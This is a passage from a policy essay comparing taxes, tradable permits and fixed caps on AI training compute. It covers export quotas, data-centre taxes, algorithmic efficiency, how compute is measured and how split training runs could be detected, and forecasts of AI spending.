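| Electricity and water in data centres | Training and use on any machine | Move to a place without the tax |

The second tax could also cover a company's use of its own machines, but the government would have to charge for that use by the unit because there is no sale price to tax. Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but a tax on it is hard to confine to AI. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether running a search engine counts if its results later help to train a model.

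The size of the tax matters as much as what it falls on. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposal by the economists Hebous and Vernon-Lin to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour for the carbon and air pollution they cause. On Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of OpenAI's electricity use, this would come to about $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year. They also think that competing with the leading companies would cost billions a year for inference alone. So a tax that is about right for pollution would hardly affect how much AI anyone builds or uses. (They object to it anyway, because it treats clean and dirty electricity alike and would encourage data centres to move.)

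To address the danger from the most capable models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits, which would make the biggest developers pay. They accept that a tax should fall early in the process if training a large model is harmful in itself, but they consider thresholds based on training compute too easy to game. They acknowledge that a tax on profits doesn't put a price on any particular harm. A developer that trains one more risky model and makes no extra profit from it would pay nothing more.

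A tax on training could be proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, with an exemption for small projects. People have discussed this idea since at least 2023. For today's language models, that product is roughly proportional to training compute, so this would in effect be a compute tax. It would fall mostly on the largest developers, since a model a thousandth of the size, trained on a thousandth of the data, would owe a millionth as much even without the exemption. The drawback is that the tenth company to train a model of a given size would pay as much as the first, although the first probably does more to advance the technology.

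The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have studied how governments could raise revenue as AI displaces workers. About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI displaces workers, the government loses revenue just when it may need to support them. Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing the services that chips and data centres produce than to taxing the chips and data centres themselves. The tax on services would exempt sales to other businesses, which makes it much like an ordinary sales tax.

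That exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but it would defeat a tax meant to protect jobs. A company that replaced its accountants with an AI service would pay no tax on the service, while someone who used a chatbot to plan a holiday would. Without the exemption, the tax would also fall on businesses that use AI to help their employees do more. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government could try to distinguish AI that replaces employees from AI that helps them, but admit that this would be difficult.

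### Objections to taxing compute

The economist Brian Albrecht argues against compute taxes in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He starts from Diamond and Mirrlees' standard result that governments should not tax goods that businesses use to make other goods. Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use compute, so taxing it makes them more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood themselves compare taxing compute to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht also cites the theory that governments should not tax capital, because when investors can move their money elsewhere, workers bear the tax through lower wages.

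These are strong objections to a compute tax as a source of revenue, but they are much weaker if compute does harm. In the running example, a tax of $40 makes firms give up 40 units that were worth $800 to them. If those units harm nobody, the $800 is wasted. But if each does $40 of harm to other people, giving them up prevents $1,600 of harm and leaves society $800 better off, not counting any benefit from spending the revenue.

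Albrecht considers the possible harm from training but doubts that it outweighs the benefits. Other developers may learn from a company's training runs, and buying more chips may make future chips cheaper for everyone. If so, the right tax could even be a subsidy. He concedes that some of this benefit may stay inside Nvidia, the leading chip designer. He is generally wary of arguments from external effects, because people can use them to justify almost anything. That is fair, but it leaves open whether training does harm. A regulator has to take some view on this, because even choosing a tax of zero depends on an assumption about the harm.

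Albrecht also says that a compute tax would raise too little to pay for large benefits, and he quotes Korinek, who agrees. This matters only if the aim is revenue. A tax meant to limit harm is bound to raise little if it stops most of the harmful activity. The economist Simon Johnson defends the tax on these grounds, as a sensible way to slow automation. Albrecht accepts that it would slow automation but doesn't think this is a good idea.

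His last two objections are practical. A law would have to say whether running a video game or correcting spelling on a phone counts as compute, and companies could move their computing to Canada or the Gulf states. Both are real problems, but a cap would need the same definitions and give companies the same reason to leave.

### Limits without trade

Many people who worry mainly about AI's dangers want a fixed limit on training compute, without taxes or trading. A draft treaty along these lines would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹, and governments would review the thresholds every year. The largest models now take around 10²⁷ operations to train, about a thousand times the threshold for the ban.

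A limit of this kind applies to each model, not to the total. Ten or a hundred companies could each train a model just below the threshold. Such a limit makes sense if a model becomes dangerous at a certain size, as the waste in the river does at the sixty-first unit. It makes less sense if the danger comes from the overall pace of progress, which also depends on how many experiments companies run.

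*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes to control the pace of AI progress by limiting the share of each company's compute that goes into making models more capable, including experiments, preparing training data, and the training itself. Companies would log everything their chips do, sort it into categories and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, the limit reduces the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises to 51 per cent.

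Limiting capabilities research to 20 per cent of a company's compute lets companies keep earning money from the models they already have. But the amount of research this allows grows with the company's total compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 66 of them for capabilities research. The limit reduces this to 20, but if the company later grows to 330 units, it can use 66 again. So if customers want far more AI than expected and companies buy chips to serve them, the limit on research loosens without any decision by the regulator.

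The online essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for research and development, which avoids this problem. It rejects token taxes, bans on new data centres and six-month training pauses as ways to slow progress, at least if used alone. A token tax is especially poorly suited to this purpose because it falls on customers and leaves the developer's own research untaxed.

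Both kinds of limit depend on telling research apart from other work. Dean and Larsen count as research anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit they have no crisp definition. They say their basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat, though they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a simpler option for a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute, possibly all of it, to serve outside customers.

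None of these limits is tradable, so a company with a very promising line of research can't buy the allowance of one that has run out of ideas. That is wasteful if the regulator only wants to limit total research. But a regulator that fears a single company getting far ahead might prefer that nobody can buy up everyone else's share.

### Approval instead of a price

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that an ordinary tax can deal with the uncertainty about AI's harm. In their model, a developer decides how many people may use a finished AI system. The developer can release it to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first, which may reveal how harmful it is. The harm depends on the number of users, and the model does not include training compute.

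If the developer and the regulator agree about the likely harm, the regulator can wait and charge the developer for whatever damage the system does. This stops working if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose the developer expects a release to earn it $100 million and cause $60 million of damage, while the regulator expects $150 million of damage. If the developer will have to pay for the damage afterwards, it still expects to gain $40 million, so it releases the system. A charge of $150 million in advance would have stopped it.

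Charging in advance has its own problem, which shows up in the testing. An optimistic developer thinks that the test will probably lead to a profitable release, so the test is worth more to it than to the regulator, and it tests on too many people. In the model, the number of test users is proportional to

Λ^(1/(1 − α)),

up to the point where a larger test would reveal nothing more. Λ is the value of the information divided by the cost of adding another user to the test. α describes how the chance of learning something grows with the size of the test. If α is one half, a developer that puts Λ at twice the regulator's figure runs a test four times as large.

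The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed. But developers would pay less tax if the regulator thought they were already worried, so they have a reason to exaggerate their fears. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator limit the number of test users directly, look at the results, and either approve the full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome without the regulator having to find out what the developer believes. A tax can match it only by working as a limit, taking all the revenue of any developer that picks the wrong number of users.

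This argument for quantities differs from Weitzman's, in which firms' beliefs about the harm play no part. Here the developer's beliefs matter because it may have to pay for the damage and because the test results determine whether it can sell the system later.

The model's assumptions also favor the regulator. Developers are never more worried than everyone else, and the public's view of the harm is treated as the right one, though a developer that has worked with a system for a year might know better. The model also assumes that a release is reversible, which is plausible for a service that a company can switch off but not for an AI model that anyone can download. If a system does damage inside the company before its release, approval comes too late, and the regulator would need some control over training or how the company uses its own models.

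### Export quotas, charges on chips and data-centre taxes

The closest any government has come to rationing compute is a rule the Biden administration published in January 2025. It would have let close allies of the United States buy unlimited advanced AI chips, while China and Russia could buy almost none. Most other countries would each have had a quota through 2027 equal to the computing power of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with more for approved companies. Countries could not have traded their quotas. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so there is no evidence of how the quotas would have worked if demand had changed unexpectedly.

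The rule was meant to control who had the chips. It would not have capped the world's compute, because chips that couldn't be exported to India could still be used in Texas.

The United States has also charged for chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips in exchange for export licences. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, for a 25 per cent share. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 per cent import tariff that applies to such chips when they pass through the United States on their way to China. The tariff resembles a Pigouvian tax, but its rate had no visible connection with any estimate of harm, so it would match any harm from China having the chips only by chance.

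Bornstein and Bedi think that the chip restrictions gave Chinese developers a strong reason to build capable models with less compute, and that DeepSeek's efficient models were one result. If so, a limit on compute may hold back capability less than its designers expect, especially after a few years.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a push in Congress to add stricter export rules to the annual defence bill. The administration issued new rules in November to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Trump also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, though he gave no details. Such a tax might increase the amount of computing done in the United States, but it would limit the total only if some companies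 decided to build less.

At home, the taxes under discussion fall on data centres. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. In Congress, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported in June that some progressives were considering a tax on tokens or on the energy that data centres use. By November, attention had moved to revenue. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes three proposals:

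- Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill would tax data centres' gross revenue, with a higher rate for those that the largest cloud companies use. The rate is still to be decided.
- Senator Ruben Gallego would set the rate at 10 per cent.
- Senator Bernie Moreno would take back the value of any incentive that a state or local government had given a data centre.

A revenue tax is a poor way to price compute. If the price of computing falls by half, a 10 per cent tax collects half as much per operation, even if each operation does as much harm as before. If higher demand raises prices, the tax per operation rises too, whether or not the harm does. Depending on how the law is written, a developer that trains a model in its own data centre may also have no revenue from the training to tax.

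Even a low tax rate on revenue can also take a large share of the industry's profits, because profits are smaller than revenue. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that even a "low single-digit rate" could push total taxes above 100 per cent of profits in some places. Cato generally opposes new taxes, and the figure depends on local taxes and the data centre's profitability, but the point about revenue and profit is sound.

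In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin writes that the full Wyden bill may not pass and that Congress is more likely to start by removing existing tax breaks. One such change, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

In the United States, a tax has one clear political advantage over a cap. Faivre and Cen note that the Senate can pass a tax bill by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster, usually 60 of 100. The Democrats will have 56 seats in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. That would let the party pass a tax, and later change its rate, without Republican votes. A system of compute permits would probably need support from both parties, and the president can veto either measure.

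## What a unit of compute stands for, and the harm it may do

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a steelworks in Poland or a lorry in Peru, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. A regulator can therefore let the two emitters trade permits one for one, and need not consider who ends up with them. Any harm from a FLOP, by contrast, comes through the model it helps to train, and depends on what that model can do, who controls it and what they use it for.

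Regulators look at training compute mainly because they can estimate it before a model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the best available filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but also an imperfect proxy for risk that should generally not decide which safety measures a developer has to take. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, take much the same view. A tax or a tradable permit relies on the proxy more heavily than a filter does. If a filter catches a harmless weather model, the developer has to fill in some forms, but a tax of $40 a unit charges that developer as much as one who uses the same amount of compute to train a model that can design pathogens.

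### One large run or ten small ones

Ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations need as many permits as one run of 10²⁷, but they produce ten weaker models instead of one stronger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give some idea of the difference. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then estimated how a model's place on the scale changes with its training compute, and how it relates to the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Together, their estimates imply that

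task length is proportional to F^0.62,

where *F* is training compute. Ten times the compute then gives a model that can handle tasks about four times as long. The exponent is rough, because the effect of compute comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the answer ranges from about three times to over five.

If harm were proportional to task length and the harm from separate models added up, the ten small runs would do more than twice as much harm as the large one. The large run would do more only if a model that can handle tasks four times as long did over ten times the harm. This is possible, since a model that can help with most steps of a cyberattack may do almost no harm until it can help with all of them.

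But the harm from separate models may not add up. Harm from accidents probably does, because each of ten developers could lose control of a model or have it stolen. Harm from misuse may depend mostly on the most capable model anyone can get, because a criminal who can already use one model gains little from nine similar ones. If so, the large run would be more dangerous than the ten small ones even if harm rose slowly with capability.

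This is a problem for a permit market, because trade moves permits to whoever will pay the most, and nothing stops the buyer from using them all on one training run.

### When fixed quotas beat tradable ones

In *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (2002), the economist Roberton Williams showed that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones when the regulated units are imperfect substitutes, meaning that using one unit less in one place does not fully make up for using one more elsewhere.

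Suppose two developers each have demand of 100 − 2x, each hold 30 of the 60 permits, and each train one model a year. The harm depends on the size of each run. One more unit does $40 of harm when a run has reached 30 units, and this rises by $8 with every further unit. Demand then turns out $10 higher than expected for one developer and $10 lower for the other. If they can trade, the first buys five permits from the second at $40, and the runs end up at 35 and 25 units. The developers gain $50 between them, but the larger run does $300 more harm than planned and the smaller one only $100 less. Society is $150 worse off than if the regulator had forbidden trade.

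If harm depended only on total compute, the same trade would add no harm and the $50 would be a clear gain. If harm depended on each run but rose by only $0.50 a unit, the trade would add $12.50 of harm and still be worthwhile. When the harm from each run is independent of the other, Weitzman's formulas for banking apply again, with developers in place of years. The best choice is then either fixed quotas or a tax, depending on the slopes, and never tradable permits, which was one of Williams's results.

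Regulators sometimes handle unequal units by setting a trading ratio, which requires a firm to hold more than one permit for each unit that does more harm than average. Christoph's multiplier for developers with weak safeguards is one such ratio. But Williams found that a ratio based on expected harm does not solve the problem. In the example, one more unit in either run does $40 of harm at the planned size, so the ratio would be one to one.

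The ratio would have to rise with the size of the run. If every unit beyond the thirtieth in a single run needed one and a half permits, the larger run would stop at just under 31 units. A simpler remedy is to limit each run to 31 units. This achieves the best outcome in the example, in which one unit changes hands and society is $10 better off than with no trade. Developers can still trade below the limit, but they have a reason to disguise one large run as two small ones.

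### Better algorithms change the unit

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will be chemically the same as one emitted today. An operation will probably train a more capable model in 2030, because algorithmic efficiency rises over time. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed cap on operations doubles in capability terms every

12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

A unit of compute doubles in capability terms when the same number of operations can train a model that would previously have needed twice as many. This takes about 7.6 months if g is 3 and about 4.6 months if g is 6.

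Estimates of g vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but their results range from no fall to fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running open models that reach a fixed score and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, finds a fall of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls, including improvements made after the main training run, and finds 16- to 60-fold a year.

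At the other extreme, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without individual innovations. The innovations they tested together raised training efficiency less than tenfold. They attribute most of the historical gain to changes that help more at larger scale, above all the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. In their experiments the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates from this work that gains independent of scale came to only about 9 per cent a year, and combines that figure with three faster estimates.

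| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a fixed cap to double in capability terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | 1.09-fold | nearly 8 years |
| Tadepalli, four estimates combined | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

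Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also says that better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms.

Even the middle of this range is alarming for a regulator. Over a five-year revision cycle, the capability allowed under a fixed compute cap would grow 243-fold if efficiency tripled each year, and almost 7,800-fold if it rose sixfold each year. The regulator could offset a threefold annual gain by cutting the cap by two-thirds every year, but if the true gain were sixfold, the capability allowed would still double each year.

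A tax per operation weakens in the same way, much faster than it would through inflation. If efficiency triples each year, the tax on the compute behind a given capability falls from $40 to $13.33 in one year and to $1.48 in three. To keep that tax at $40, the rate would have to rise to $1,080 by the end of the third year.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are more encouraging for limits on the size of each run. If most gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale, keeping runs small also keeps developers from getting the full benefit of those algorithms, so such a limit should weaken more slowly than the headline estimates suggest.

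### When efficiency surprises the regulator

A regulator can write the expected gain in efficiency into its rule, but it will sometimes guess wrong. Suppose algorithms turn out 20 per cent more efficient than it expected, so that each unit of compute does the work of 1.2 planned units, or 1.2 "effective units". Each effective unit does $40 of harm, and firms value effective units as they valued ordinary ones before, so the right amount is still 60 effective units.

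A cap of 60 units now allows 72 effective units. A tax of $40 a unit comes to $33.33 per effective unit, and how much firms expand depends on the slope of their demand curve. The table compares the running example with a flatter demand curve through the same point. It leaves out the cost of chips and electricity.

| Effective units used | Steep demand (c = 1) | Flat demand (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
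| Right amount | 60 | 60 |
| Cap of 60 units | 72 | 72 |
| Tax of $40 a unit | 67 | 87 |

With steep demand, firms run out of valuable uses quickly and need only 56 ordinary units under the tax, fewer than before the advance. Demand for compute has fallen while the harm from each unit has risen, so the tax comes closer to the right amount than the cap does. With flat demand, firms find so many new uses that they want 72 ordinary units under the tax. Demand and harm have risen together, as they do for ozone on sunny days, so the cap comes closer.

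Surprises in efficiency favour a cap if a 1 per cent fall in the cost of effective compute leads firms to use more than 1 per cent more of it. Otherwise, they favour a tax.

Other advances may affect demand and harm differently. A method that makes models more reliable could raise what customers will pay and lower the risk of accidents, which would favour a tax. A technique that helps models read X-rays may raise demand without changing the harm. The argument that useful advances are also dangerous is most convincing for general improvements in capability, because the same skill that lets a model repair software also lets it break into software.

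A regulator could avoid much of the problem by taxing or capping effective compute directly. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better proxy for risk, but consider it much harder to measure. The estimates in the earlier table vary so widely that developers would have plenty of room to dispute a regulator's figure.

### Compute spent outside the main training run

Pre-training is the long initial run in which a language model learns from a large body of text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in this run, because fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses, usually took about 1 per cent as much. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model.

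That advice soon became outdated. Ho and colleagues find that every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely. A tax on pre-training alone would encourage developers to shift compute to reinforcement learning. This is a form of leakage, even though the chips stay in the same place.

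Counting all training is hard. In reinforcement learning, most of the work can be running the model to produce attempts. This looks like ordinary inference, and Dean and Larsen count it as inference in their accounts. Developers also use models to write training data for other models. The introduction to the EU's AI Act suggests counting both fine-tuning and the production of such data. Heim and Koessler objected that many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep measuring it.

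Final training runs also account for a minority of spending on research compute, according to the title of a March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A cap on final runs would therefore leave developers free to spend heavily on the experiments that make those runs more efficient.

Developers can also substitute inference for training by using a smaller model and more computation per answer. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance by about a factor of ten. If permits make training expensive, developers can save money by doing the reverse, training with less compute and using more for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules it examined places any duty on inference. Epoch AI's *Publications*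 reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

Distillation creates another gap between compute and capability, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get far more capability than the small run would normally produce. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their efficiency estimates for this reason. If a regulator counts only the small run, distilled models are almost untaxed. If it also counts the large run, it has to decide how to divide that compute among all the models trained on the large model's answers, including those of competitors who only bought access to it.

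### A gradual slope or a hidden threshold

Whether marginal harm rises gently or steeply with compute is largely a matter of opinion, because nobody has measured the harm. Capability seems to rise fairly smoothly, with each tenfold increase in compute adding roughly the same amount of capability on Ho and colleagues' scale within a family of models. Pistillo and colleagues accept the general pattern but add that there are "occasional surprising leaps". Even smooth gains in capability could cause a sudden jump in harm if the last missing skill made a whole attack possible.

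People who expect gradual harm, such as more fraud and minor accidents, have good reason to prefer a tax, and needn't worry much about how developers divide their compute between runs. Anyone who thinks that a model becomes catastrophic at a known size should prefer a limit on each run. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such a limit works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and any model trained below the limit is safe.

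People who believe in a threshold rarely claim to know where it is. Averaging over the possible thresholds removes the jump in harm, as it did for the river. Expected marginal harm was flat for the river, but for compute it may fall, because the possible thresholds span several powers of ten.

Suppose the threshold lies between 10²⁷ and 10³¹ operations and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step. Going from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷ then carries a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing it. Adding the same 10²⁷ operations to a run of 10²⁸ raises the chance by only 1 percentage point. If crossing the threshold does harm *M*, the expected harm from one more operation is

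M / (F × ln 10⁴),

which falls as the run grows. Total risk still rises, to 25 per cent at 10²⁸ operations and 50 per cent at 10²⁹.

Falling marginal harm can make a moderate tax the worst choice, even though it looks like a strong argument for a tax. If expected marginal harm falls more steeply than demand, society loses most at the point where the two are equal. A developer that has gone that far has already taken on much of the risk, and its gain from continuing would exceed the remaining expected harm. The best policy is then either a strict limit near the bottom of the range or hardly any limit, depending on how large M is. Someone who thinks M includes human extinction will choose the strict limit.

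The smoothing also works only on average, so it does not help a regulator that guards against the worst case. A regulator may be able to learn from models as they grow. If dangerous skills show up in tests before they are fully developed, the regulator can raise the limit on each run in small steps and stop when test results are worrying. Weitzman's comparison leaves out this benefit because his regulator learns nothing until the next revision.

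Tadepalli studies a different threshold, at which AI research starts to speed itself up without growth in compute or human staff. In his model, this happens if two rates of return both exceed one. The first describes how fast research makes AI more efficient, and the second describes how fast AI becomes able to do more research tasks. His baseline estimates are 1.07 for the first and 3.45 for the second. Both rates exceed one in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns readers not to treat that figure as a probability.

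The amount of compute does not appear in either condition. In this model, a smaller stock of chips would delay the acceleration but not prevent it, so the main effect of a cap would be delay. However, the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. If that compute turns out to be a bottleneck, a cap could do more than delay the acceleration.

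### Models that last and permits that wait

Like carbon dioxide, a trained model can go on doing harm for years. The developer can delete its own copy, but nobody can recall a model once it has been published or stolen. The accumulation argument for a carbon tax might therefore also apply to compute.

But a year of training compute adds proportionally far more to the existing stock than a year of carbon emissions does. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If total training compute grew fivefold a year, each year's use would make up 80 per cent of all training compute ever used; if it grew 2.5-fold, 60 per cent. At either rate, the existing stock would be smaller than a single year's use. In Newell and Pizer's calculations, the tax's advantage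 over permits was no longer secure once the existing stock fell below 20 times a year's emissions. If harm depends on accumulated compute, a regulator can't count on having several years to correct a tax that was too low.

Saved permits are riskier too. A developer that banks compute permits can later train a model it could not otherwise have built, whereas a power station that banks sulphur permits can later emit more from the same chimney. Suppose a developer receives permits for 10²⁶ operations a year, saves them for two years and spends three years' worth on one run in the third, while algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That run is equivalent to one of 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations with first-year algorithms, or 27 times what the developer's permits allowed in the first year. Better algorithms account for a factor of nine and banking for a factor of three. Borrowing permits from later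 years also makes a larger run possible, and does so sooner.

The regulator could cut each saved permit to a third of its value every year, which would cancel the benefit of waiting for better algorithms but still let developers pool permits. A limit on the size of each run would prevent pooling directly. Making permits expire is the simplest solution, but it risks a shortage like the one in Los Angeles. A shortage might do less damage here, because a developer can usually postpone a training run, while a power station has to meet demand during a heatwave, but the developer may still lose a lot if its rivals don't wait.

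### Counting operations and finding split runs

The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that none of them has an independent technical way to check the figures. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that there was no standard way to count training compute. They thought the details were not critical, because the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year and a developer just below a threshold would soon cross it anyway. Under a tax, however, the details matter in every run, because a developer that finds a counting method that gives a total 20 per cent lower pays 20 per cent less tax.

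Large runs are hard to hide. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would keep about 100,000 of these chips busy for a year. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use for billing. Ansari reports that software using such signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where customers had no reason to disguise it. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several providers.

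A plain tax or a plain cap with trade gives developers no reason to split their runs if the regulator counts all compute, because ten runs of one unit cost as much as one run of ten units. Developers can save money by splitting runs when the rule exempts small runs or charges large ones at a higher rate, as the remedies for concentrated compute do. A developer might train one model across many small clusters, or train a small model and later expand it. *Beyond Training* lists expansion among the known ways of staying below a threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and spending more on inference.

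*The Closing Window* considers several responses to training across small clusters. A government could limit the memory of any cluster it does not monitor, lower the size at which monitoring starts, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Each makes enforcement more intrusive, and skilled developers might still disguise their traffic.

Chips that counted their own operations would be harder to fool. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but they were built for finding faults, and Ansari thinks they would be weak against a determined cheat. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of roughly five and a half to eight years. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six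 years, or about what 100 A100s can do in a year. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the same drop will take under four years. Secure meters could therefore arrive after dangerous runs have become small enough to hide, although Gundlach and colleagues found that small runs may benefit much less from new algorithms.

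## Who would trade compute permits, and how unknown is their demand?

Even a regulator that could measure compute use perfectly would have to guess how much compute developers will want, and developers often guess wrong themselves. In 2026 the largest buyers of AI chips revised their spending plans within months, and the price of renting a chip rose though many people had expected it to fall.

### Forecasts and outcomes

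*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what the four biggest buyers tell investors about their capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and their equipment.

| Planned spending in 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
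| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total rose by about 14 per cent in nine months. For comparison, the standard deviation of Borenstein and colleagues' forecast of California's emissions over eight years was a little over 7 per cent. Microsoft blamed its October cut on late deliveries of capacity from other firms, so the cut doesn't point to weaker demand.

Forecasters disagree about whether spending will rise or fall in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, and Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). But PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut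 within six months.

OpenAI's spending plans to 2030 have moved further. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of a $1.4 trillion commitment, but in February 2026 the company set a target of about $600 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* later reported a projection of around $750 billion. A July presentation put it at $856 billion, 43 per cent above February's figure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the February target covered compute while the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure, so part of the gap may come from the difference in definition. In November, 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reported that Bernstein analysts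 had added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and reached only $614 billion.

Spending also depends on the price of compute, which has been just as hard to predict. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, normally lose value as faster ones come out. When the price-data firm Ornn started, everyone asked why the cost of compute would go up, its co-founder told Semafor (*The future of AI is an AI futures market*). By late October 2026, rental prices had risen since January by 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. The figures come from Ornn via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in good news about AI.

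A regulator can't infer demand for training directly from these figures. The budgets also cover running finished models and, in Amazon's case, things other than its cloud business. And if a developer's budget and the price of compute both double, the developer can buy no more compute than before.

### What compute futures could tell a regulator

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes contracts on the cost of renting an H100 or a B200, each for 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. The contracts would settle in cash and run up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. CME, an American exchange, planned to start trading on 5 October but could not get regulatory approval in time, Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls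 at the CFTC*. At the end of October the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, was still weighing more than 100 responses to its request for comments, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). At least two rival exchanges have similar plans.

If these markets attract enough traders, a regulator could see each day what people with money at stake expect compute to cost in one, two or three years. A sudden jump in the price for 2028 would be a warning that something had changed, well before any developer reported its training runs.

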